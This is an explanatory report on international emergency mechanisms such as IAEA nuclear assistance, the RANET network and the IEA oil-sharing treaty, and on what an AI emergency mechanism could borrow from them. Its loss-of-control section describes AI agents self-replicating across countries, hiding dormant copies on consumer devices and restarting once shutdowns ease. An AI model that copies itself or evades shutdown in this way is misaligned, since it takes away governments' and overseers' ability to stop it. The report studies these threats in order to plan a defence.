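# Standing international mechanisms for joint technical emergency action, and what an AI emergency mechanism could borrow from them

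## What joint emergency action means and why AI raises the question

A standing international mechanism for joint emergency action is an arrangement that states or their agencies set up before any emergency, with named contact points, procedures and resources that stay in place between emergencies. During an emergency, the members contribute people, equipment, stocks or measures to a common response. Several such mechanisms are decades old. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can arrange for foreign experts to help a state after a radiation accident. Oil-importing countries release emergency stocks together when supply fails, and space agencies point their satellites at floods and earthquakes when a disaster authority asks.

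Researchers have begun to ask whether artificial intelligence could cause an emergency of the same kind, one that no country can handle alone and that leaves no time to negotiate a response from scratch. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, lists "stabilization and emergency response" as one of seven models for a new international body on AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

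### Telling, consulting and acting

In an emergency, a treaty can require its members to tell other states what has happened, consult with them, or act with them. Some of these duties demand much more of a government than others, and words such as "coordination" and "response" obscure the differences.

Two treaties show the difference. The IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is about sharing information. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident may physically affect, giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location.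 It must then give them what it knows about the release, including its quantity and composition, the weather that will carry it, monitoring results and the protective measures under way outside the site. It must update this information at suitable intervals, and every party to the convention must keep a contact point available around the clock.

The same treaty contains a more softly worded duty to consult. If an affected state asks for further information or consultations, the notifying state must respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". The treaty places no further duties between states in an accident, so a government could comply fully without sending its neighbour doctors, a monitoring team or equipment.

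The companion treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers joint action. Under it, a state can call for help, and members tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available.

The distinction is a useful test for proposals on AI, because their labels are a poor guide to their content. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, calls for "joint-response mechanisms" against the misuse of AI across borders, but the measures it proposes are standard procedures for sharing information, investigating together and collecting evidence. The precedent it cites is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. These measures would be useful to police forces, but they would not by themselves get a dangerous system switched off in a second country.

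### Three forms of joint action

Joint action can mean helping one stricken state at its request. In nuclear assistance, for example, one or more states send what they can to the state that asked. Most of the benefit stays in that country, and a member that sends nothing does not undo the work of the others. The response cannot begin until the government admits that it needs help.

Joint emergency action can also mean that all members contribute at the same time, as in the International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based organisation of mostly oil-importing countries whose members must hold emergency oil. The emergency need not centre on one country. Oil trades on a world market, so a barrel that one member releases eases the shortage for other members and for countries outside the agency. Dividing the burden is hard because every government would like the price to fall without drawing down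 its own stocks.

The remaining form is a shared service that any registered user can call on. Under the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", space agencies pool their satellites, and an Authorized User, usually a national disaster authority, can request images of an affected area. The agencies agreed on the terms in advance, so they don't have to negotiate them during each disaster.

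Each form needs an activation, which formally starts the response, and a trigger, the measured or judged condition that permits or requires activation. Each also depends on pledges, the resources members have registered or promised in advance. An emergency can call for more than one form at once. In an epidemic, foreign teams may travel to the country with the outbreak while every other country watches for cases of its own.

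### Sum, best effort and weakest link

How much one member's absence matters depends on the task. Economists have worked this out for public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods into those that depend on the combined efforts of states, such as slowing climate change; those that a single best effort can supply, such as diverting an asteroid; and those that depend on the states that contribute least, such as eradicating polio. The examples come from Anomaly's (2009) review of the book.

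To express the difference, let each of *n* countries contribute an effort *x*, and let *X* be the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys. The last column of the table is for an example with five countries, in which four contribute 10 units each and the fifth contributes nothing.

| Type of task | Rule | Example | Result with efforts 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Slowing climate change | 40 out of a possible 50 |
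| Single best effort | X = the largest x | Diverting an asteroid | 10 out of a possible 10 |
| Weakest link | X = the smallest x | Eradicating polio | 0 out of a possible 10 |

Emergency oil is a sum task because every barrel adds to the total. Satellite mapping comes close to a best-effort task, because one clear image of the right valley may be all rescuers need. Disease eradication is a weakest-link task. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis*, a paper on three tropical diseases, notes that a single country's failure to eliminate a disease is enough to prevent its eradication.

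In theory, countries have less incentive to free-ride on weakest-link tasks than on best-effort ones. When a task depends on the best effort, a country can enjoy the whole benefit even if another pays for the rocket, so each has a reason to wait. But a country that holds back on a weakest-link task worsens the result for itself too, and the extra effort of others does not make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least when the weakest effort decides the result and most when the best effort does.

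This reasoning is encouraging only up to a point, because it assumes that every participant wants the good and can contribute, and either assumption can fail among states. A government may lack the staff or legal powers to do its part, or may not believe in the danger. It may also hesitate because it doubts that others will act. According to the paper on tropical diseases, each country's decision is likely to depend on whether other countries are eliminating the disease too. By Anomaly's account, Barrett concludes that if a failed state can be the weak link, all the others have a selfish reason to help it become stronger.

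The cost of compliance also matters. Barrett credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Anomaly accepts this but adds that the chemicals it restricted had cheap substitutes, so compliance was a much smaller sacrifice than cutting greenhouse gases. Disconnecting data centres or networks would be expensive, and incentives that look good on paper may not be enough to get members of an emergency mechanism to do it.

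### Loss of control, and copies in several countries

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both people passively giving control away and an AI system actively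 undermining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, with some justification, that work on the subject often never defines "control".

An emergency mechanism's definition of loss of control affects when it can act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the "extremely costly or impossible" wording to limit the subject to catastrophes, and acknowledges that other frameworks are broader. That wording is reasonable for planning but would make a poor trigger, because members would have to wait until the easy opportunities to stop the system had passed. A very low trigger, however, would summon an international response to failures that a company can end by turning off a server. Somani and colleagues found that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and experts disagree widely about how likely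 such an incident is.

Borders matter in an AI emergency because a model can be copied to other computers. A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and the software that runs them. As long as the weights are only on computers the developer owns or rents, the developer can stop the model by shutting those computers down. This does not stop a working copy on someone else's hardware. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described the result in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026): "So now there's no one to turn you off".

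*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that every copy of a self-spreading agent must be disabled to stop it. In the paper's own trial, on deliberately vulnerable machines, a chain of copies spread from Canada through the United States and Finland to India in under three hours. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that models may be months from being able to spread to everyday connected devices such as ovens and televisions, according to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026). The stronger models in the company's tests completed the whole process, but in simplified trials with some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

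Suppose copies of one AI system are running in four countries. A Canadian court order does not bind a data centre in India, and the Finnish police cannot seize a server in Ohio. Each government can act only on machines within its own territory, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that once a self-copying population of agents is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. If three of the four countries clear their machines and the fourth does not, the copies in the fourth can spread back into the other three. Epidemics pose the same weakest-link problem. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, starts from the observation that an outbreak in one country that relaxes its controls puts all the others at risk.

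Timing makes stopping the copies harder, because if countries act one after another, the copies can move to those that haven't acted yet. Gruetzemacher proposes simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, but for accidental loss of control, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. The same framework classes swarms of self-replicating agents as adversaries, and its response to adversaries is a series of increasingly severe steps, including a coordinated international response. Even simultaneous shutdowns may not be enough, because Gruetzemacher describes how a system could hide dormant copies on consumer devices and restart from them once governments relaxed their measures. Members would then have to keep their measures in place until they had removed the threat, and the first to relax them early would give the system a chance to restart.

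The resemblance is not exact. A copy needs hardware that can run it, so countries without suitable machines would not need to act. For a model that needs data-centre chips, the list of countries that must act could be fairly short. The warning about household devices matters partly because it would make that list much longer. Partial success may also be worthwhile, since removing nine copies in ten can slow the damage and leave more time to respond, even if the tenth can start the spread again. Economists use the term "weaker-link" for intermediate cases like this, in which the smallest effort counts most but larger efforts elsewhere still help. Many AI emergencies might be of this kind.

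Some parts of the response do not depend on the weakest member. Working out how a system spreads, or building a tool that finds and removes its copies, is a best-effort task that one capable laboratory could do for everyone. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has suggested such a tool, an AI "hunter/killer", which Gruetzemacher regards as hypothetical but worth study. But using it on the affected machines in every country would again depend on the weakest member.

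Some specialists think the scenario is exaggerated. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the AI agents in the incidents of summer 2026 had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne blamed one of the incidents on negligence, and other experts find it far-fetched that bots could overrun an internet as divided as today's. These objections matter when judging how likely a large emergency is and whether "rogue" is the right word for it. They matter less when designing a response, because a self-copying program has to be removed from every machine it runs on, whether it got there through a goal of its own, a careless test or a criminal's instructions.

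A government that wanted a mechanism for such a case would first have to settle who may start the action and on what evidence, since the country where the copies are running may not be the one that notices them, and may not want to ask for help. It would also have to know whether members are pledging specialists, computing power, or a legal power to disconnect machines at short notice. The terms on which help enters another country are likely to be the most delicate part, because the help might be foreign engineers or foreign software working inside a rival's networks. Gruetzemacher notes that a response to a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

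## How a state asks for and receives nuclear assistance

Nuclear assistance is the clearest working example of help that goes to one affected country at its request. Governments negotiated the treaty that governs it within five months of the Chernobyl accident. Their experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and drafted both this treaty and the notification treaty, in time for a special session of the IAEA's General Conference in September.

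The preamble to the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* mentions existing arrangements for mutual help between countries, and guidelines that the IAEA had been developing for them, so the drafters had material to work from. They also made it easy for the treaty to take effect by requiring only three states to consent. Norway did so on the day of signing and the Soviet Union in December. Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations, followed in January 1987, and the treaty entered into force on 26 February. West Germany and Greece had been applying it provisionally since they signed. The text leaves a lot to each government, which makes this speed less surprising.

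### What the treaty asks of each side

A state that needs help may ask another state, either directly or through the IAEA, or it may ask the IAEA itself or another intergovernmental organisation. It can do so even if the accident happened outside its territory. For example, a country downwind of a foreign reactor can ask for teams to measure contamination on its farmland. A state can also ask another country to take in people who need medical treatment or temporary relocation.

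The requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it needs and, where practicable, give the assisting state enough information to judge how far it can meet the request. If the requesting state doesn't know what it needs, as may happen in the first hours of an accident, the two states work out the scope together.

When a state requests help, the IAEA must make available the resources it has set aside for this purpose and promptly pass the request to states and organisations that may have what the requesting state lacks. It must also coordinate the help internationally, but only if the requesting state wishes, so a government can use the IAEA to find help and still run the operation itself. The IAEA owes these services to its own member states as well as to the parties to the treaty.

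Every state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and reply, stating the scope and terms of any help. A state can comply by promptly refusing. States must also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, what help they could make available and on what terms, "especially financial". The resulting list covers possible help and does not commit states to sending it.

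### Control, secrecy, money and liability

Under the treaty, the requesting state directs, controls, coordinates and supervises all help on its territory unless the two sides agree otherwise. An assisting state that sends people should consult the requesting state and name one person to keep immediate operational supervision of its staff and equipment. A French monitoring team in Romania, for example, would have a French leader but work under the overall direction of the Romanian authorities. The assisting state still owns the equipment it sends, but the requesting state must protect that equipment and the visiting staff and, as far as it can, provide local facilities.

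Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn through the operation and use it only for the agreed help. An assisting state need only "make every effort" to coordinate with the requesting state before it tells the public about its help.

An assisting state may provide help for free or charge for it. When deciding, it must consider the nature of the accident, where it began, the needs of developing countries and the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must pay promptly, but the assisting state can waive or postpone payment at any time. The United States has declared that it may expect reimbursement unless it explicitly says otherwise.

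The treaty requires the requesting state to give foreign personnel the privileges and immunities they need to do their work. Specifically, it grants them immunity from arrest, detention and legal process for what they do as part of that work, and exempts them from taxes and duties on it. The requesting state may not tax or seize their equipment. The personal protections cover only people the requesting state has accepted, so it can turn an individual down. In return, the visitors must respect local law and stay out of domestic affairs.

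A foreign crew can cause harm while helping, for example by spreading contamination as it moves a radioactive source or by injuring a bystander with a truck. The requesting state cannot sue the assisting state for such harm. It must also deal with claims from third parties, and compensate the assisting state for any of its people who are killed or injured and for lost or damaged equipment. The only exception in the standard text is wilful misconduct by the individuals responsible.

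Governments that join the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* may opt out of its listed immunities and its liability rules when they join. They may also opt out of its dispute procedure, which lets either side go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if a year of consultation fails. Many have used these options, as the declarations attached to the convention show.

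| Term | Parties that exclude it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Listed privileges and immunities (Article 8, paragraphs 2 and 3) | About 20 | Australia, Canada, France, India |
| Liability and compensation (Article 10, paragraph 2) | About 23 | Canada, France, India, Türkiye |
| Binding settlement of disputes (Article 13, paragraph 2) | 36 | China, India, Russia, United States |

Fifteen states, including France, India and Spain, exclude all three. Others have narrowed the terms. Austria, China and Finland will not apply the liability rules to gross negligence, and Norway does not grant foreign helpers immunity from civil lawsuits. The United Kingdom exempts another state's helpers from tax only if their help is free.

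The opt-outs on immunity and liability matter most in the country that receives help, because it would grant the immunity and bear the claims. Of the 31 parties to the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* that have working nuclear power plants, eight exclude the listed immunities in full: Argentina, Canada, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Spain. A team sent to one of them would have only the general promise of "necessary" privileges, unless the governments agreed on more. The United States has made the exclusions reciprocal, so it owes another country's team no more than that country would owe an American one.

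Governments can fill the gaps left by these exclusions with an agreement for the particular mission, but officials would then have to negotiate over lawsuits and taxes during an emergency. Avoiding such negotiations is one of the main reasons to have a standing mechanism.

Some declarations are political rather than legal. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria each stated that joining the treaty did not mean recognising Israel. Israel objected to the Iraqi and Saudi statements and announced that it would treat both countries as they treated it. Saudi Arabia also accepts no duty to help foreign teams cross its territory unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned. Hostile states can belong to the same treaty partly because it does not require them to deal with each other.

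### The Response and Assistance Network

The treaty requires parties to report what they could send, but it does not specify what a useful team should be able to do. In 2000 the IAEA set up an Emergency Response Network of qualified teams that would respond quickly and, in principle, within their own region. Too few states took part. According to the manual for the network's successor, the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), national authorities asked in 2003 for proposals to improve participation, and experts drew up the concept for RANET the following year (IAEA, 2018). In July 2005 the authorities accepted it as resolving the problems that had kept states away.

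A state joins RANET by registering its National Assistance Capabilities, which are the experts, equipment and materials it could use to help another country. Its competent authority, the national body responsible for nuclear emergencies, submits the registration. The IAEA checks it against technical guidelines that set out the functions, expertise, equipment and expected results for each capability. States must update their entries at least every two years. They can also register a private company's resources if they first certify that these are suitable. A state can invite an IAEA team to review its registered capabilities. If a capability falls short, the IAEA removes it until the state fixes the problem.

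The capabilities fall into eight areas:

- advice on a damaged reactor or other nuclear installation
- searching for and recovering lost or stolen radioactive sources
- radiation surveys
- sampling and laboratory analysis of air, soil, water and food
- assessment of the radiological consequences, with advice on protecting people
- decontamination
- medical support
- dose assessment, which means working out how much radiation a person has received

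The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* includes psychological support for casualties' families and first responders under medical help, and robots and drones under equipment that a damaged plant might need.

The manual sets detailed requirements for readiness. Team members need valid passports, current immunisations and a signed statement that they are willing to go. If the accident has destroyed local infrastructure, they bring their own food and water for 72 hours. A missing customs form can delay equipment such as radiation detectors, so states should obtain an ATA Carnet, a customs document that lets goods enter 86 countries and territories temporarily without import duty.

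Registration does not automatically oblige a state to help. For each request, the state's competent authority decides whether its people and equipment are available.

### From request to deployment

With the network in place, a request goes through these steps:

1. The requesting state's competent authority fills in a form on the IAEA's emergency website, or sends a fax or telephones. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre can receive requests at any hour. The request gives the place and time of the emergency, the organisation in charge, a person to contact and the types of help required.
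2. An emergency response manager at the IAEA checks that the emergency is nuclear or radiological and appoints an assistance officer.
3. The assistance officer looks for the capability in the register. If nobody has registered it, the officer may approach states that have shown it in exercises or past emergencies.
4. The officer alerts states that might help, and they reply with offers. To protect confidentiality, the IAEA shows the request only to states with registered capabilities and those that the requesting state has named.
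5. The requesting state decides which offers to accept, and the officer works with all sides on an assistance action plan.
6. Once everyone has signed the plan, the assisting states activate their teams.

If the requesting state cannot define its needs, the IAEA may send a small mission first. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the mission gives immediate advice on the ground and recommends whether more teams should follow.

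The assistance action plan turns the treaty's general terms into an agreement for one emergency. It sets out the tasks, the teams and their leaders, and who pays. It also covers confidentiality, immunities, public information and how the mission will end. In the standard text, the requesting state promises "unfettered access" to the people, places and information that the mission needs. This concession goes further than any in the treaty, and a government makes it only after it has asked for help and knows which teams are coming.

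The plan adds another negotiation before anyone leaves. The manual has no deadline for approving it, only a request that states act in a timely manner. It gives more specific times for the reports afterwards, with the mission leader usually reporting within a week of the end of the mission and the IAEA producing a final report within 60 days. Simple information or advice does not require a plan, so a government can start getting answers while officials arrange the rest of the assistance.

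Nuclear assistance can be on site or remote. A field assistance team travels to the requesting state with its equipment. The IAEA can combine several teams into a joint assistance team, whose field leaders form a command under one mission leader. Under external based support, specialists work from their own offices, hospitals or laboratories, for example by analysing samples or advising doctors. This avoids much of the trouble over immunities, customs and transit because nobody has to cross a border, but physical tasks such as picking up a radioactive source need a team on site.

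The IAEA may pay to deploy the first people and equipment, but it accepts no liability for what states send. States must insure their own responders or bear the risk. Either side can end the assistance at any time after consultation, and the IAEA can stop a mission if it becomes unsafe or the host is not following the plan.

### Who has joined, and how ready they are

The treaty has 131 parties: 127 states and four international organisations, including the World Health Organization. Kyrgyzstan joined most recently, in September 2025. Far fewer parties have registered anything in RANET. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* counts 43 of the 129 parties at the time, or a third, and reminds parties that they have a legal duty to report what they could make available. In February 2020, India became the 35th state to register, according to the IAEA's *Assistance Regardless of Distance*.

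The gap between 43 and 129 is less serious than it looks, because the duty to report extends only as far as a state's capabilities, and many parties have no nuclear industry and little to send. Of the 31 parties that now run nuclear power plants, 24 were in the network in early 2020, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Japan. RANET therefore includes most of the countries that know how to deal with a damaged reactor. Its more serious weakness is that registration does not show whether a team could leave the next day.

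The IAEA tests part of this process through its ConvEx exercises, which range from simple communications checks to a large simulated accident every three to five years. The 2017 simulation was the largest up to that time, with 83 member states and 11 international organisations, according to an IAEA brochure.

In June 2025 Romania hosted the seventh large exercise, which simulated a severe accident at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant over 36 hours. The IAEA told its General Conference that year that Romania had made a simulated request for help. Field teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States then practised measuring radiation together, and the exercise included monitoring from the air. The exercise tested whether people from different countries could work to one plan, but it was a less demanding test of speed because the teams had known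 for months that they were going.

When the IAEA sent test messages in 2024, only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed them, down from 51 per cent in 2023. Some of those that did not respond might still answer a real alert, since a test is easy to ignore. But the treaty requires contact points to be available continuously, and the procedure depends on someone reading the message.

### What happened when states needed help

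The best-known cases of nuclear assistance happened outside power plants. In September 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Relatives and neighbours passed the glowing caesium powder around for days before anyone recognised the danger. Four people died. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. Specialists from abroad, including American doctors, helped Brazilian teams treat the injured.

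In December 2001 three men gathering wood near the village of Lia in Georgia found two hot metal objects in the snow and kept them close for warmth overnight. The objects were strontium sources from abandoned Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January 2002. With advice from IAEA experts, a Georgian team recovered the sources in early February, working in very short turns to limit each person's exposure. Hospitals near Paris and in Moscow treated the two men with the worst injuries, one of whom died in 2004.

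Neither Brazil nor Georgia was a party to the treaty at the time. Brazil had signed it but did not ratify it until December 1990, and Georgia joined only in 2018. As IAEA members, both could still turn to the agency. In these cases, having a known office to call and governments willing to send specialists seems to have mattered more than the treaty's legal force.

The mechanism was not used in the largest nuclear accident since Chernobyl, the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. Japan had been a party to the convention since 1987, but according to the IAEA manual, nobody requested assistance under the convention and RANET played no part. Japan did accept foreign help in other ways. It asked the IAEA for expert missions, which measured radiation and advised on food safety, and American aircraft surveyed the contamination. This did not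 breach the convention, which allows direct arrangements between states.

Japan probably bypassed RANET partly because the network had limited help to offer a country with three melting reactors. Japan had its own radiation specialists, and RANET did not yet have a separate area for advice on what to do inside a damaged plant. The IAEA added one in the 2013 edition of the manual, after reviews of the accident. A country with a close ally and a strong nuclear industry might still prefer to ask that ally for help.

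In Ukraine, where the emergency has no clear end, the IAEA has run a long programme of support since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, rather than a short mission. Its staff stayed at four nuclear power plants and the Chernobyl site throughout 2024. The programme has also delivered safety and security equipment, provided medical help for plant workers and dealt with the effects of the Kakhovka dam's destruction. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in 2022 that the agency was doing this work through the framework of the two 1986 conventions.

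The limits of this assistance are clearest at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where Russian troops are stationed. The treaty makes the requesting state responsible for protecting those who come to help, but Ukraine does not control the site, which came under direct attack on 7 April 2024. IAEA staff there can observe, report and advise, and they give other governments information that does not depend on either army, but they cannot force anyone to stop fighting.

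In 2025 the IAEA was revising the manual, including its action plan templates, citing recent requests for equipment through RANET. Templates built around visiting experts may not suit a government that mainly wants generators or detectors.

### Whether consent is a weakness

Critics of the treaty mainly object that it obliges no state to help and that nothing happens until the stricken state asks. Defenders usually reply that so many states joined because the treaty let them decide whether to ask for help and whether to give it.

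The absence of a duty to help has done little visible harm so far. In Goiânia and Lia, people lost time before they knew that radiation was involved, and in 2011 Japan made no request under the convention. A duty to send experts would not have changed any of this. It would also be hard to enforce, because 36 parties reject binding dispute settlement. The lack of a duty could do more harm in an emergency that threatened several countries at once, because governments would have good reasons to keep their specialists at home and could do so even if they had registered with RANET.

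The need for a request is the more serious problem. A government that is hiding an accident, or has not grasped how bad it is, can delay help to its own people indefinitely. Neighbours can ask for assistance for themselves, and the IAEA can offer its good offices, but neither gives a foreign team the right to enter the country where the accident happened. This limit is partly tolerable for radiation because neighbours can monitor food, shelter people and treat the sick on their own territory. It would be much less tolerable for an emergency that could only be stopped at its source, such as one caused by copies of an AI system running in a country that refuses help.

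The requirement for consent may explain why so many states joined the assistance convention. About 20 of them entered reservations refusing to promise standard immunities even to helpers they had invited, and it is hard to imagine the same governments agreeing to admit teams they had not invited. But the companion convention on early notification has roughly as many parties, even though it places a firm duty on the state where an accident happens. States do accept obligations in this field when the burden is low. Telling the neighbours about an accident causes a government some embarrassment, but sending scarce specialists into a contaminated area, or letting foreigners into a reactor, demands much more of it.

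Members could take on firmer duties without being forced to accept or send help. They could promise to answer every test message, to reply to a request within a fixed number of hours, or to keep one registered team ready to travel. The response to the 2024 test messages suggests that the first promise alone would be a real improvement.

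## The oil-sharing treaty of 1974 and why its automatic trigger was never used

Nuclear assistance begins when an affected state asks for it, but the founders of the IEA wanted a severe oil shortage to set off a joint response even if no government asked for help or voted to give it. They had just been through the crisis of 1973–74, when Arab producers restricted exports and the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to about $12 (Paterson and Fleming, *The International Energy Agency*, 2021). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries, already had a plan for sharing oil among its European members, but it could act only by unanimous agreement and did not use the plan.

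Sixteen countries signed the IEA's *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* in Paris on 18 November 1974. The treaty requires members to prepare in normal times for a shortage, defines how large a loss of supply triggers the response, and gives a formula for dividing the remaining oil. Paterson and Fleming wrote in 2021 that no disruption had yet reached the treaty's threshold. As far as anyone could measure, that is true for the members as a group, but at least one country passed the threshold in 1979 and the response still did not start.

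### Reserves, demand cuts and triggers

The treaty first required each member to hold emergency reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports, based on the previous year's average. Members raised this in steps to 90 days from January 1980. Governments meet the requirement with public stocks, which they or their agencies own, with oil that companies hold, or with both. The treaty would also let a country count spare oil wells or the capacity to switch to other fuels, but by the mid-1990s members had not agreed how much these should count toward the total.

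The group as a whole has held far more oil than it must. In July 1986 its stocks equalled 193 days of net imports, according to the IEA's history of its first two decades. This total overstates what members could use in an emergency. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined the arrangements several times. Its *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) points out that the reserves include oil that companies need for normal operations, and that several members had been below 90 days for two years or more.

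Members must also keep a plan ready for cutting oil consumption quickly. Each chooses its own measures, such as lower speed limits, driving bans on alternate days, limits on heating, or rationing. A country may use reserves above the required level instead of cutting demand. By the mid-1980s the United States intended to rely mainly on higher prices, along with early sales from its government reserve.

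The treaty has three triggers. All of them compare the loss with average consumption over a recent period of four quarters.

| Loss of supply | Cut in demand | Who shares oil |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7% for the group | Every member cuts consumption by 7% | All members, by formula |
| At least 12% for the group | Every member cuts consumption by 10% | All members, by formula |
| More than 7% for one country | That country absorbs the first 7% | The others supply the rest, in proportion to their consumption |

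Expected losses count toward the trigger as well as actual ones, so the response could begin while the last tankers loaded before an embargo were still at sea.

### Activation by default

Article 19 of the treaty gives the first decision to the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, who numbered about 125 in 1980. The staff must make a "finding" when a loss reaches one of the triggers, or when they can reasonably expect it to. They consult oil companies and report the finding to member governments immediately.

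A committee of senior government officials meets within 48 hours to check the figures, and it has another 48 hours to report to the Governing Board, on which every member government sits. The Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report and then has another 48 hours to stop the response, limit it or change its timing. If the Board does none of these, the finding stands on the eighth day, and members have 15 days to put the measures into effect.

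These limits add up to 23 days. The IEA's history gives a maximum of 24 and treats it as a worst case, because the Board can shorten the procedure when it agrees that the matter is urgent.

Under the treaty, the response starts by default after a technical finding unless members vote to stop it. In 1994, stopping it required the votes of about 75 per cent of member countries, which together had to hold at least 60 per cent of the votes. Large oil consumers have more votes, but neither the United States nor the European Union's members could block activation alone.

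A later version of the IEA treaty, with 25 members, shows how hard this requirement is to meet. Stopping a group-wide response takes 19 countries with at least 105 of the 175 votes between them. Any seven countries can therefore keep the response going, and so can the United States, which has 46 votes, together with Japan and Germany. Stopping help for a single country takes 22 countries. Abstentions and absences make stopping harder, because the number of votes required does not fall.

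The measures also lapse when the Secretariat finds that the loss has dropped below the trigger, unless a special majority votes to continue them.

In a 1980 speech, *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, the agency's legal adviser, Richard Scott, described the system as more or less automatic. Governments had given up the vetoes that threatened to frustrate the OECD in 1973 and 1974, and relied instead on international civil servants, who had no national oil supply to protect.

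However, the default works only if the Secretariat makes a finding. A member that believes it qualifies can ask for one. If the Secretariat has not made it within 72 hours, the member can take its case to the committee and then to the Board, where approval requires 60 per cent of the weighted votes and half of the countries voting. This leaves the member in a fairly weak position compared with one whose claim the Secretariat accepts.

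The finding also requires judgement, although it is expressed as a percentage. The staff can calculate normal supply from past statistics, but they have to estimate the loss from industry forecasts, company advice and diplomatic reports.

### How the formula divides a loss

Once a group trigger takes effect, Article 7 determines how much oil each country may have. Let *Cᵢ* be a country's normal consumption, *r* the required cut in demand, and *Eᵢ* the reserves it must hold. The calculation has five parts:

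- Permissible consumption: *Pᵢ = (1 − r) × Cᵢ*
- Group shortfall: *S* = total permissible consumption − oil still available to the group
- Reserve drawdown obligation: *Dᵢ = S × Eᵢ / total E*
- Supply right: *Rᵢ = Pᵢ − Dᵢ*
- Allocation: *Rᵢ* − the country's own production and remaining net imports

A positive result in the last line gives the country a right to more oil. A negative result obliges it to supply some.

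Suppose the group has three countries. A consumes 10 million barrels a day, B consumes 6 million and C consumes 4 million. A produces 6 million and imports the rest, while B and C import all their oil. C then loses half its supply, or 2 million barrels a day, which is 10 per cent of the group's consumption, so the 7 per cent trigger applies.

| Million barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
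| Normal consumption | 10.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Normal net imports | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 14.00 |
| Supply after the loss | 10.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 |
| Permissible consumption | 9.30 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.60 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Supply right | 9.13 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 18.00 |
| Right (+) or obligation (−) | −0.87 | −0.68 | +1.55 | 0.00 |

After the cut in demand, the group is still 0.6 million barrels a day short. The formula divides this shortfall among the countries in proportion to their required reserves, which are proportional to imports, so B has to draw the most. C can claim about 1.55 million barrels a day, of which A supplies 0.87 million and B 0.68 million. With the oil from its reserves, each country can then consume 93 per cent of its normal amount. Without the treaty, C would have had only half of its normal amount.

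The treaty has no fines or formal sanctions, but a member that neglects its own preparations gets no extra oil to make up for it. If C had let its reserves run down, its supply right would still be 3.55 million, because the formula subtracts C's required drawdown whether or not C has the oil. The same applies to a country that fails to cut its demand.

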